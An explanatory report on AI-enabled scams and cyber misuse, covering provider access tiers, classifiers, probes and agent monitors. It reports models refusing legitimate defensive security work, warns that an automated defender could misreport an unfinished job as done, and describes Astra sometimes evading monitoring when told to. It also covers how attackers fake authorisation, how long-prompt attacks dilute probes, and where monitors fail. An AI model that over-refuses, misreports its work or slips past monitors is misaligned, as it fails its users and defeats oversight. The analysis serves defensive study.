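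SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. The figure is probably much lower than the actual losses to scammers who used AI, but it can also include losses in which scammers did not use AI. Most of it comes from investment fraud, and a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading system" could reasonably mention AI in a complaint even if a person wrote every message.

The rise in total losses also does not show what AI contributed. IC3's total grew by 26% in a year, while the number of complaints rose from 859,532 to more than a million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The increase in complaints, about 17%, accounts for roughly two thirds of the growth in losses, and larger losses per complaint account for the rest. One would expect more victims if language models had made it easier for scammers to converse with more people,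 but more complaints could also mean that a larger share of victims came forward. Some growing scams hardly need a model. In a consumer alert, the FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government imposters to text messages about unpaid road tolls, and scammers can send one standard text to any number of phones.

Most losses never reach these statistics. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is about 15 times the losses people reported for that year, and nearly as much as Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of what individuals worldwide lose to cybercrime. The uncertainty is so large that AI could have added billions of dollars in losses and no one could tell from the totals.

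### Whether conversation was the limit

One view is that easily generated text matters little to scammers, because they were never short of text. They need ways to reach people, staff who can persuade victims to pay, and bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to move the money through. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues give this view some support. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. If the labour was that cheap, replacing it would save the syndicates little.

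The same interviews also contain the best evidence against it. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled the rest, including taking the victims' money, laundering it and managing the operation. Even badly paid workers can hold only so many conversations, so scammers drop anyone who replies slowly, has little money or keeps expressing doubts. Scammers have much less reason to drop these people once a conversation costs a few cents. These people are the most likely new victims, for the same reason that small companies become worth attacking when break-ins get cheaper.

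Costs have probably changed since those interviews, which ended in 2025. Squire's conversations were short, and a romance scam might take thousands of messages instead of three, but the cost could rise many times from 2.5 cents and still be low. Trafficked workers also cost more than their wages, because they need housing and guards, and the compound's managers have to secure protection from local officials. Police can also raid a building full of people more easily than they can find a rented server.

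The difficulty of laundering money does not currently seem to limit scams much. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, and nothing in the interviews suggests that scam centres were turning victims away because they had nowhere to put the money. This doesn't prove that criminals could launder twice as much at the same price.

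Which view is right depends mostly on the size of the payment. Small payments, such as a $70 delivery fee or a handful of in-app coins, move through ordinary payment services, and the conversation with the victim used to be the main expense. Models remove most of that expense, and GTG-15001 suggests that criminals have noticed. Getting into the app stores was harder for the studio, which designed its apps to hide their payment system during Apple's and Google's reviews. Companies that control access to customers can therefore still stop this kind of fraud.

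A victim of investment fraud may send tens of thousands of dollars. Language models can bring many more people to the point of paying, but each of them then needs attention from one of the syndicate's few senior staff, and accounts that can receive large transfers. If models tripled the number of trusting victims, a syndicate would need about three times as many people for the last stage, unless it trusted a model with that stage too. Losses to investment fraud should therefore rise more slowly than the number of conversations.

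### Asking a chatbot for a second opinion

People also use language models to identify scams. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT for this millions of times a month, which it estimated was up to three times as often as people used it to run scams. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT correctly recognise every scam operation described in the report when users asked about it. One of its investigators pasted in a suspicious text from a supposed TikTok recruiter, and ChatGPT identified it as a scam.

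The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person who checks a message protects at most themselves and a relative, while a scammer who has a message translated may send it to hundreds of people. The number of scam uses is also more likely to be too low than the number of checks, because OpenAI can only count the scam uses it recognises.

Language models seem to be good at detecting phishing emails. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. In an earlier round with several models, the models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. Someone who already has doubts about an email will naturally ask whether it is suspicious.

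People deep in a romance or investment scam often don't doubt it, and scammers try to prevent doubts from arising. The Poipet network told its targets to keep their conversations secret. False Witness used ChatGPT to write fake confidentiality agreements, which would discourage victims from showing the "lawyer's" messages to a friend, a bank or a chatbot.

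## Why harmful and legitimate requests look alike

A chatbot may write a message for a scammer and later check the same message for a worried relative. Knowledge or work that serves both attackers and legitimate users is called dual use. Two people can make the same request for very different purposes.

The wording of a request sometimes reveals its purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical request to delay a hospital's emergency power unless the requester's user account is still active. It is hard to think of an honest reason for that, but most requests reveal far less about their purpose.

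### Three pairs of users

A security tester and an intruder who notice the same known flaw in a company's web server may both ask a model whether the flaw is exploitable and what an attacker could reach through it. Only the tester has a contract with the company, but the tester can ask the question without mentioning it.

A provider may not be able to tell whether a request is harmful even if it knows who is asking. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 cases claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. Companies pay these bounties to outsiders who report flaws, so if the extortionist had asked a model to help write the reports, a criminal would have been asking for help with legitimate work.

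A companion app and a romance scam can also give a model the same persona instructions, as GTG-15001's dating apps showed. The difference is whether users know that the character is invented, which the instructions don't show.

A bank's fraud trainer might ask a model for a convincing message from a fake delivery company, so that staff can practise spotting one. A fraudster might ask for the same message to send to the bank's customers. The trainer needs the message to be realistic, so if the model deliberately wrote a bad one, it would fail the trainer as well as the fraudster. It could label the message as an exercise, but the fraudster would delete the label.

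### What a text can reveal

A provider that has only the text can still estimate the chance of misuse. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after reading = odds before × (how often malicious users send the text ÷ how often legitimate users send it)

A text's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a malicious user is to send it than a legitimate user is. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious and a particular text has a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds that the sender is malicious are 1 to 999 before reading the text and 20 to 999 after, which is a chance of about 2%.

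Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 users are malicious. If 40 of them send the same request, and so do 2% of the legitimate users, the provider receives it from 40 malicious users and 1,998 legitimate ones. Refusing all of them would turn away about 50 legitimate users for every malicious one. For a sender to be as likely malicious as legitimate, malicious users would have to be 999 times as likely as legitimate users to send the request.

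If malicious and legitimate users send the same text equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the text doesn't change the odds that the sender is malicious. Neither a better model nor a human expert with unlimited time could improve on this, because the text doesn't contain the information they would need.

An attacker who is refused can also push the likelihood ratio towards 1 by finding out how professionals phrase the same question and copying them. A ratio measured on last year's attackers may therefore be too high for this year's.

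Whether the model should answer depends on the stakes as well as the 2% chance of misuse. In this example, refusing everyone is better if the harm from helping one attacker is more than about 50 times the benefit of helping one legitimate user. A ratio that high seems unlikely for a sample scam message, which a fraudster could copy from their own inbox. It is much more plausible for an exploit that can spread between computers by itself.

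Additional clues raise the estimated chance of misuse quickly if they are independent. A second clue that is also 20 times more common among malicious users would raise it from 2% to 29%, and a third to 89%. Clues that tend to appear together add less. Once the provider has learned what it can from the wording, any further clues have to come from context.

### Where context comes from

How strongly a piece of context suggests that a request is legitimate depends largely on how hard it is for an attacker to fake. An attacker can claim to have permission in one sentence. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they were authorised testers, and Claude went on to attack real organisations.

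Linder and colleagues wrote two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and erase the audit logs. The versions differed only in their introductions, yet three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. Refusing people who announce a malicious purpose is sensible, because legitimate users almost never announce one, but it only stops attackers who are candid.

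A request to a model often identifies its target, such as a web address or a folder of code, without showing who owns it. Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to look for flaws in their own source code, but stolen code looks much the same as the user's own. Legitimate users may not own the target either. Volunteers do useful work by searching open-source code they didn't write, which anyone may download, and professional testers attack systems they don't own. A provider could ask users to prove that they control a website, for instance by placing a file on it, but an intruder who had taken over the site could do that too.

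Earlier messages can show a purpose that isn't clear from a single request. If a user asks how to word a ransom demand and then how to copy a customer database, the first question gives the context for the second. A more careful attacker asks the second question in a new conversation, or spends an hour on harmless defensive questions first. Sometimes the history is missing for technical reasons. OpenAI's monitoring system for agents that exceed their instructions can't link certain API requests because they carry no lasting identifier.

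Tool results are harder to fake than a user's claims. An agent receives the output of its commands, which may show a live system with real customers' names and employees logging in. An attacker who wants those customers' data has to access the real system. However, the attacker can run the commands personally and show the model only selected results. Practice networks also imitate live ones, so a model may confuse exercises with real attacks. Even a live system doesn't prove that the user lacks permission, because companies pay testers to attack their live systems.

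Still, some actions reveal more than others. Guru and colleagues found that common methods, such as targeted phishing, appeared about as often among their highest-risk accounts as among their lowest-risk ones. Extracting stored passwords from a system and working through remote-access services were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Hired testers also extract passwords, but Anthropic had banned every account in the sample. The study therefore can't show how much more common these actions are among malicious users than among legitimate ones, which is the comparison a provider needs.

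### How providers sort cyber requests

Because a user's purpose often remains unclear, providers sort requests partly by what the answer could be used for, whoever is asking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two kinds of activity that the company blocks by default. "Prohibited use" is work that people almost always do maliciously and that has little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" is work that has legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting a flaw to test a system. Professionals can apply to have the block lifted for dual-use work, but not for prohibited work.

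Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, covers newer models and replaces the single level of access for verified users with three. It keeps the same basic division:

| Category | Examples | Who can use Claude for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | Everyone |
| High-risk dual use | Analysing malware, checking that a flaw is exploitable, authorised attacks on a company's systems | Verified users, depending on their level of access |
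| Prohibited | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion | Nobody |

A denial-of-service attack floods a system with traffic until it stops working. Companies sometimes do this to their own servers to test how much traffic they can handle, so a ban with no exceptions probably blocks some legitimate users. The ban on extortion is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that it depends on the user's purpose. Copying a database to hold it for ransom can look like a routine backup until someone drafts the ransom demand.

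OpenAI decides what to restrict partly by scale. It restricts large-scale searches for flaws by agents, and the development of exploits that combine several flaws, for users outside its trusted access scheme, which gives verified users abilities withheld from the public. It also trained Astra to refuse most dual-use work for accounts it considers higher risk, so whether a request is answered can depend on which account sends it.

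Linder and colleagues, whose framework comes from the security company Irregular, propose judging each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the work takes
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Requests involving the same folder of private code can contribute very different amounts to an attack. Searching the code for typing errors contributes nothing, and searching it for security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for any flaw found contributes much more. If the user also wants the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model would be doing nearly the whole attack.

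The framework can also separate requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques treat as the same. One example is a request for help making a program start automatically when someone logs in to a Windows computer, and another is a request for much the same on network equipment. Experts rated the Windows request as quite common and low in risk, since plenty of ordinary software starts that way, and the other as uncommon, harder to do and riskier.

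The likelihood ratio compares how often malicious users and legitimate users make a given request. Linder and colleagues mention the frequency among malicious users only as a possible addition. Without it, rarity among legitimate users is a weak clue, because defenders also have tasks that come up once a year. The experts found frequency highly subjective to judge, and Linder and colleagues recommend using data from real traffic instead.

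A provider that sorts requests by content decides whether an answer is worth giving when either a security tester or an intruder might be asking, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this method works less well when an attacker divides the job into many small requests that each contribute little.

### Measured refusals of security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

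The models refused some of the most useful work most often, including 43.8% of requests about hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none about reading logs. A student can rephrase a refused request and try again, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender might leave the system exposed while reporting the job as done.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. The words may not have caused the refusals, because people who use them may also be asking for riskier things. They also can't explain most of the refusals, since the published rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word and that these requests account for roughly one refusal in eight. A program that predicted refusals from the overall meaning of each request scored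 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the alarming words and any claims of authorisation scored 0.57.

The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves probably caused some of the refusals. The models refused 50% of requests that had both an alarming word and a claim of permission, but that figure appears to be based on only about ten requests.

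Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure to take authorisation into account. But under the odds formula, a claim of permission should lower suspicion only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do. Only about one in 18 student requests included such a claim. If attackers make it more often than that, models are right to treat it as a warning sign. The competition data contain no requests from attackers, so they can't show whether this is the case. Either way, a defender who explains the situation may get a worse result.

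Those models are now two years old. In OpenAI's own more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.4% of red-teaming tasks (simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences) with its ordinary safeguards, and 76.9% for defenders approved under Daybreak Blue.

Even Daybreak Blue makes little difference for more advanced work, such as combining exploits or getting past a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for a higher level of access, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about persistent refusals.

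The tests show that a professional tester without OpenAI's approval gets very little help from these models with simulated attacks. The percentages are not rates of wrongful refusal, though, because OpenAI intends to refuse much of this work to people it hasn't approved, and the tests don't measure how often legitimate users ask for it.

### Complaints and replies

Complaints grew louder in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, and the US government restricted the model through export controls. Security leaders then published an open letter in the model's defence. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter's description of Fable 5's strict safeguards as a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". According to CyberScoop, workers had reported online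 that the model wouldn't do basic defensive tasks. The security leaders wanted to show that Fable 5 was safe to release, so they had a reason to stress how strict it was. But the jokes and complaints had begun before the letter, among people who wanted to use the model.

The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a model that scores text for signs of prohibited activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon had found in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. When a request is blocked, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to another model, Opus 4.8. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objected that the safeguards still flag defensive work and send it to weaker models. No setting of a classifier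 that reads only text could have satisfied both the government, whose restrictions pushed Anthropic to block more, and the defenders, who wanted it to block less.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, not only Anthropic's. The best-documented case is still the one at Hugging Face, where commercial models' safeguards blocked analysis of the July intrusion. The company's investigators used an open-weight model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model ready on their own machines, but wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing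 a commercial model on real malicious files before an emergency.

Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, which was somewhat too strong because Anthropic was already taking applications from defenders. But a company under attack can't comfortably wait for a decision on its application. Anthropic's target for its basic level of access is two days, and the agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

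Both providers admit that they block legitimate work, and their main answer is to verify more defenders. OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, and Anthropic added its three levels of access in October. Verification can work for people who can wait. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a block in Claude Code, followed by approval for dual-use work a few days after registering. The error message said that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, but the *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

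Anthropic warns approved users to still expect some blocks on work that their level of access allows. A request from a verified account is more likely to be legitimate, but an attacker may have taken over the account, and the provider still has to judge what each request is for.

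## Classifiers that read requests and replies

Large providers receive far too many requests for people to read, so software has to screen most of them, often while the user waits. Suppose someone who plans to demand money for the key asks a model for a program that encrypts a company's files. The model may refuse because of its training. A classifier may score the request before the model answers. A probe, which is a small classifier, may score the model's internal activations, rather than the text, as the model reads the request. Another classifier may score the reply as the model writes it. Providers combine these checks in different ways.

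### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. It found that this worked poorly for cybersecurity, where a question can be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has focused the training on whether the answer is safe. If a user asks for a ransomware encryption program, a model trained this way might explain how companies recover from ransomware but not write the program.

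Developers also train models to withstand jailbreaks. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had other models write jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra's high refusal rates probably don't just reflect familiarity with attacks it saw in training. Because attackers can keep trying, OpenAI also ran a test that counted a series of attempts as a failure if any of them produced an unsafe answer.

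Models refuse undisguised requests more reliably, but how reliably depends on what other instructions they have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without the extra classifiers, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API with no added instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat app. The test covers 16 kinds of harm, so it is weak evidence about cyber requests in particular. The results suggest that a company building a product on the API gets a less cautious model unless it writes its own safety instructions.

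### Scoring the request

A separate classifier doesn't depend on the main model refusing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained one classifier to read requests and another to read replies. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", here a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the classifiers learn from them to distinguish harmful content from permissible content. Anthropic adds varied versions of the examples to make the classifiers harder to fool, and a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect them from real attacks.

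For Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, then repeatedly added attacks that automated attackers had invented.

The classifier produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which activity is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the recall, which is the share of misuse that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate activity that it flags. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", and it widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

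### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing what to write next. A probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at one token, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training finds values of w and b that give high scores to harmful conversations and low scores to harmless ones.

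Probes add little computation because the main model has already done most of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on all of its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

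Training a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may open with the same ten sentences, and a probe that learned equally from every token would score all ten at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. They also average its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

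### Scoring the reply

If the model starts to write the encryption program anyway, a classifier can score the text as it appears and stop the reply partway. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the reply classifier never saw the request, so it could miss a harmful reply that looked innocent on its own. The 2026 design replaces the separate request and reply classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This check takes about 50% more compute.

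When a classifier flags a conversation, the provider can block the reply, hand the request to a weaker model, or let the conversation continue and save it for later review. OpenAI uses both real-time monitors and what it calls offline detection. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, so a false alarm leaves a programmer with a worse answer instead of none.

The fallback also limits an attacker to the help the weaker model can give. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently on all of the company's tests of hacking ability. However, those tests use explicit requests for things like working exploits. The conclusion holds for attackers who hide their purpose only if the classifiers also fire on disguised requests.

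### A cheap check before a costly one

Running a good classifier on everything is expensive, and most of the money goes on conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. Providers therefore often run a cheap check on all traffic and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. The average cost per conversation is

cheap check + (share passed on × costly check)

If the compute-heavy check uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, Anthropic's first approach used about 0.43 units on average, because a small classifier used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic to that check. Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%. The average fell from 0.43 to about 0.055 units, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

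The low-compute probe can raise many false alarms, because a flag only leads to a closer look. But it must miss few malicious conversations, because any it passes as harmless never reach the more compute-intensive classifier. If the probe misses 5% of them, even a perfect second classifier can't catch that 5%.

First-stage checks, which use little compute, differ in what they detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's published systems begin with a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology. Anthropic's biological and chemical system checks for jailbreaks from the start. When it also runs the classifier that needs more compute, it averages that classifier's score with the probe's, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

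*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. This combination did slightly better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement. Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to the public version of Gemini.

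### What the published tests measured

| System | Misuse tested | Misuse that got through | Legitimate use flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts | 0.38% of traffic at first; 0.073% for a later version | Adds 23% to the cost of running the model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The same | 1 serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | 3.5% of the earlier system's |
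| Google's chosen probe | Cyber | 8.6% of short attack requests | 0.7% of ordinary coding requests; 6.7% of harmless security requests | Less than 1/10,000 of a language model's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cyber | Almost nothing in Anthropic's own test set | Less than Fable 5 at launch, more than Opus 5 | Not stated |

The traffic percentages in the Anthropic rows are shares of everything users sent, so they include any real misuse. Because misuse is so rare, they are nearly the same as false positive rates.

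Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's flag rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but this comparison overstates the new design's effect. Their rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probe and the exchange classifier were added. The new design's saving in computing is more impressive than its lower flag rate.

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the new system is harder to break. A jailbreak counts as "serious" here if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They found one, and the chance of finding no more than one at that rate is roughly 12%. Comparing the most successful jailbreaks also supports the conclusion. Four of those against the older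 system worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while nobody in the test found one like that for the final system in more than 1,700 hours.

Those results come from weapons questions and may not carry over to hacking, for two reasons. First, Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble common defensive ones and somewhat resemble ordinary programming, whereas hardly anyone has an everyday need for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Second, the definition of success is different. Someone who wants to break into one company may need only one working exploit, so a jailbreak that fails on the other seven questions could be enough.

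The first difference seems to matter in Google's tests. Its probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. The test cases were deliberately hard, so these percentages don't describe everyday traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a classifier, missed only 21% of the disguised attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security requests.

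According to an Anthropic figure in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions at launch. This is hard to compare with the weapons system's much lower 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, the Fable 5 figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cyber, and Anthropic meant to block some of those requests regardless of who sent them.

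Fable 5.1's nearly perfect recall is less informative than it looks, because Anthropic chose the test examples and a test can't show whether the next version is better once a system catches almost everything in it. Kramár and colleagues used harder examples and found many misses.

None of these figures measures how well a classifier catches fraud. Anthropic's cyber classifiers cover phishing that delivers malware, but it lists fraud and scams without malware as outside their scope and leaves some related activities to separate classifiers. A classifier would probably catch a smaller share of a romance scammer's harmless-looking messages than of requests for ransomware.

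### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is a small enough share of all activity (the base rate), even a detector with a tiny false positive rate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The odds are the same whether calculated for a single request or a day's traffic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are malicious. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the provider would need about 105 people working eight-hour days.

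Now the provider adds another check, which runs only on the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 malicious sessions and 100 innocent ones. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, and two people can review them. But 19 malicious sessions get through instead of 10.

| | Malicious sessions | Innocent sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
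|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After one check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After both checks | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

This calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. The innocent sessions that one check wrongly flags are likely to be those that look most like attacks, such as a student asking how a famous breach worked, and the other check may wrongly flag them too. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless security requests. If all 10,000 false alarms came from harmless security requests, a second check with that 14% error rate would keep 1,400 of them instead of 100, and only about one in 18 of the remaining alarms would be real.

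Providers can reduce the problem by combining detectors that work differently. In tests on jailbreak attempts about weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier caught more attacks. This is good evidence that probes and classifiers miss different attacks, but weaker evidence that they raise different false alarms.

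The same detector's alarms are much more reliable when misuse is more common. If 10,000 of the 10 million sessions were malicious, it would flag 9,000 of them along with the same 10,000 or so innocent sessions, so almost half of the alarms would be real even without another check. A provider could therefore use it to detect a widespread scam, even though it would be useless for finding a handful of spies.

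False alarms also fall unevenly on users. If only 1% of sessions involve security work and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall false alarm rate of 0.1% means that one security session in ten gets flagged. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their system, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security request, because they wanted almost no false alarms for ordinary users.

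### Long transcripts

Agents make detection harder partly because they read and write so much text. A chat may be only a few hundred words long, but a coding agent can read entire software libraries before it does anything suspicious. The long prompts in Google's tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the text.

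Those 100 tokens barely affect the score of a simple probe that averages over the whole prompt. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe of this kind missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score anywhere in the text avoids this dilution, but makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would be flagged 59% of the time. One of Google's probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82% of long coding prompts.

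The version Google chose averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ordinary ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

These probes read only the model's input. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses classifiers that assess the conversation, and it weighted their training data towards long tasks by agents, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. After studying its 832 banned accounts, the company also began developing signals for patterns that can't be seen in a single request. The patterns Guru and colleagues list include an agent carrying out many stages by itself and an agent changing its approach after a failure.

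### Stopping an agent in time

The purpose of code may become clear only when it runs. The same script for compressing a folder and sending it to another server could be used for a nightly backup or a theft, depending on the address it is given or what the folder contains. A monitor therefore needs to see the agent's tool calls and their results as well as the user's request.

By the time a monitor sees the results of an agent's command, the command has already run. A provider can withhold a chat reply until a classifier has checked it, so the draft harms nobody. But if an agent has already sent a customer database to an attacker's server, stopping the agent doesn't bring the data back. The monitor therefore has to decide before the command runs, without the evidence its results would provide.

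Waiting for the monitor's decision slows the job. If the monitor needs two seconds for each of 200 tool calls, it adds almost seven minutes. The provider can reduce the delay by letting reading and searching go ahead while the monitor works and holding back only actions that would be hard to undo, but an attacker can do a lot of harm by reading.

The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long task. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per action and independent errors, a harmless job of 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to 1%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.005%. An alarm halfway through may waste an hour's work or leave a system half repaired.

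OpenAI now monitors agents in real time, mainly for severe misalignment, meaning that the model is doing something it has no permission to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a monitor covers all use of Astra with tools outside the company, at "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought (the working notes the model writes before it acts), and intervenes when it detects severe misalignment. OpenAI has separate monitors for misuse, such as an agent carrying out a criminal's instructions.

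Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. This is plausible because the agents took many openly hostile actions, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it ran the tests.

Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and puts less incriminating material in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These findings are a reason to watch what agents do as well as what they write about it, though the tests don't show that a criminal could get the public version to evade monitoring.

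### How providers test and repair classifiers

Classifiers can be circumvented, so providers hire people and build software to find ways around them before attackers do. In Anthropic's automated test, an attacker model can make up to 400 calls to the protected model. It has to achieve a concrete goal in an isolated practice system, such as encrypting a victim's files, and software checks whether it succeeded. The attacker model gets feedback when it is blocked and can return to an earlier point to adjust its approach, which makes this a tougher test than a fixed list of bad requests. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5.

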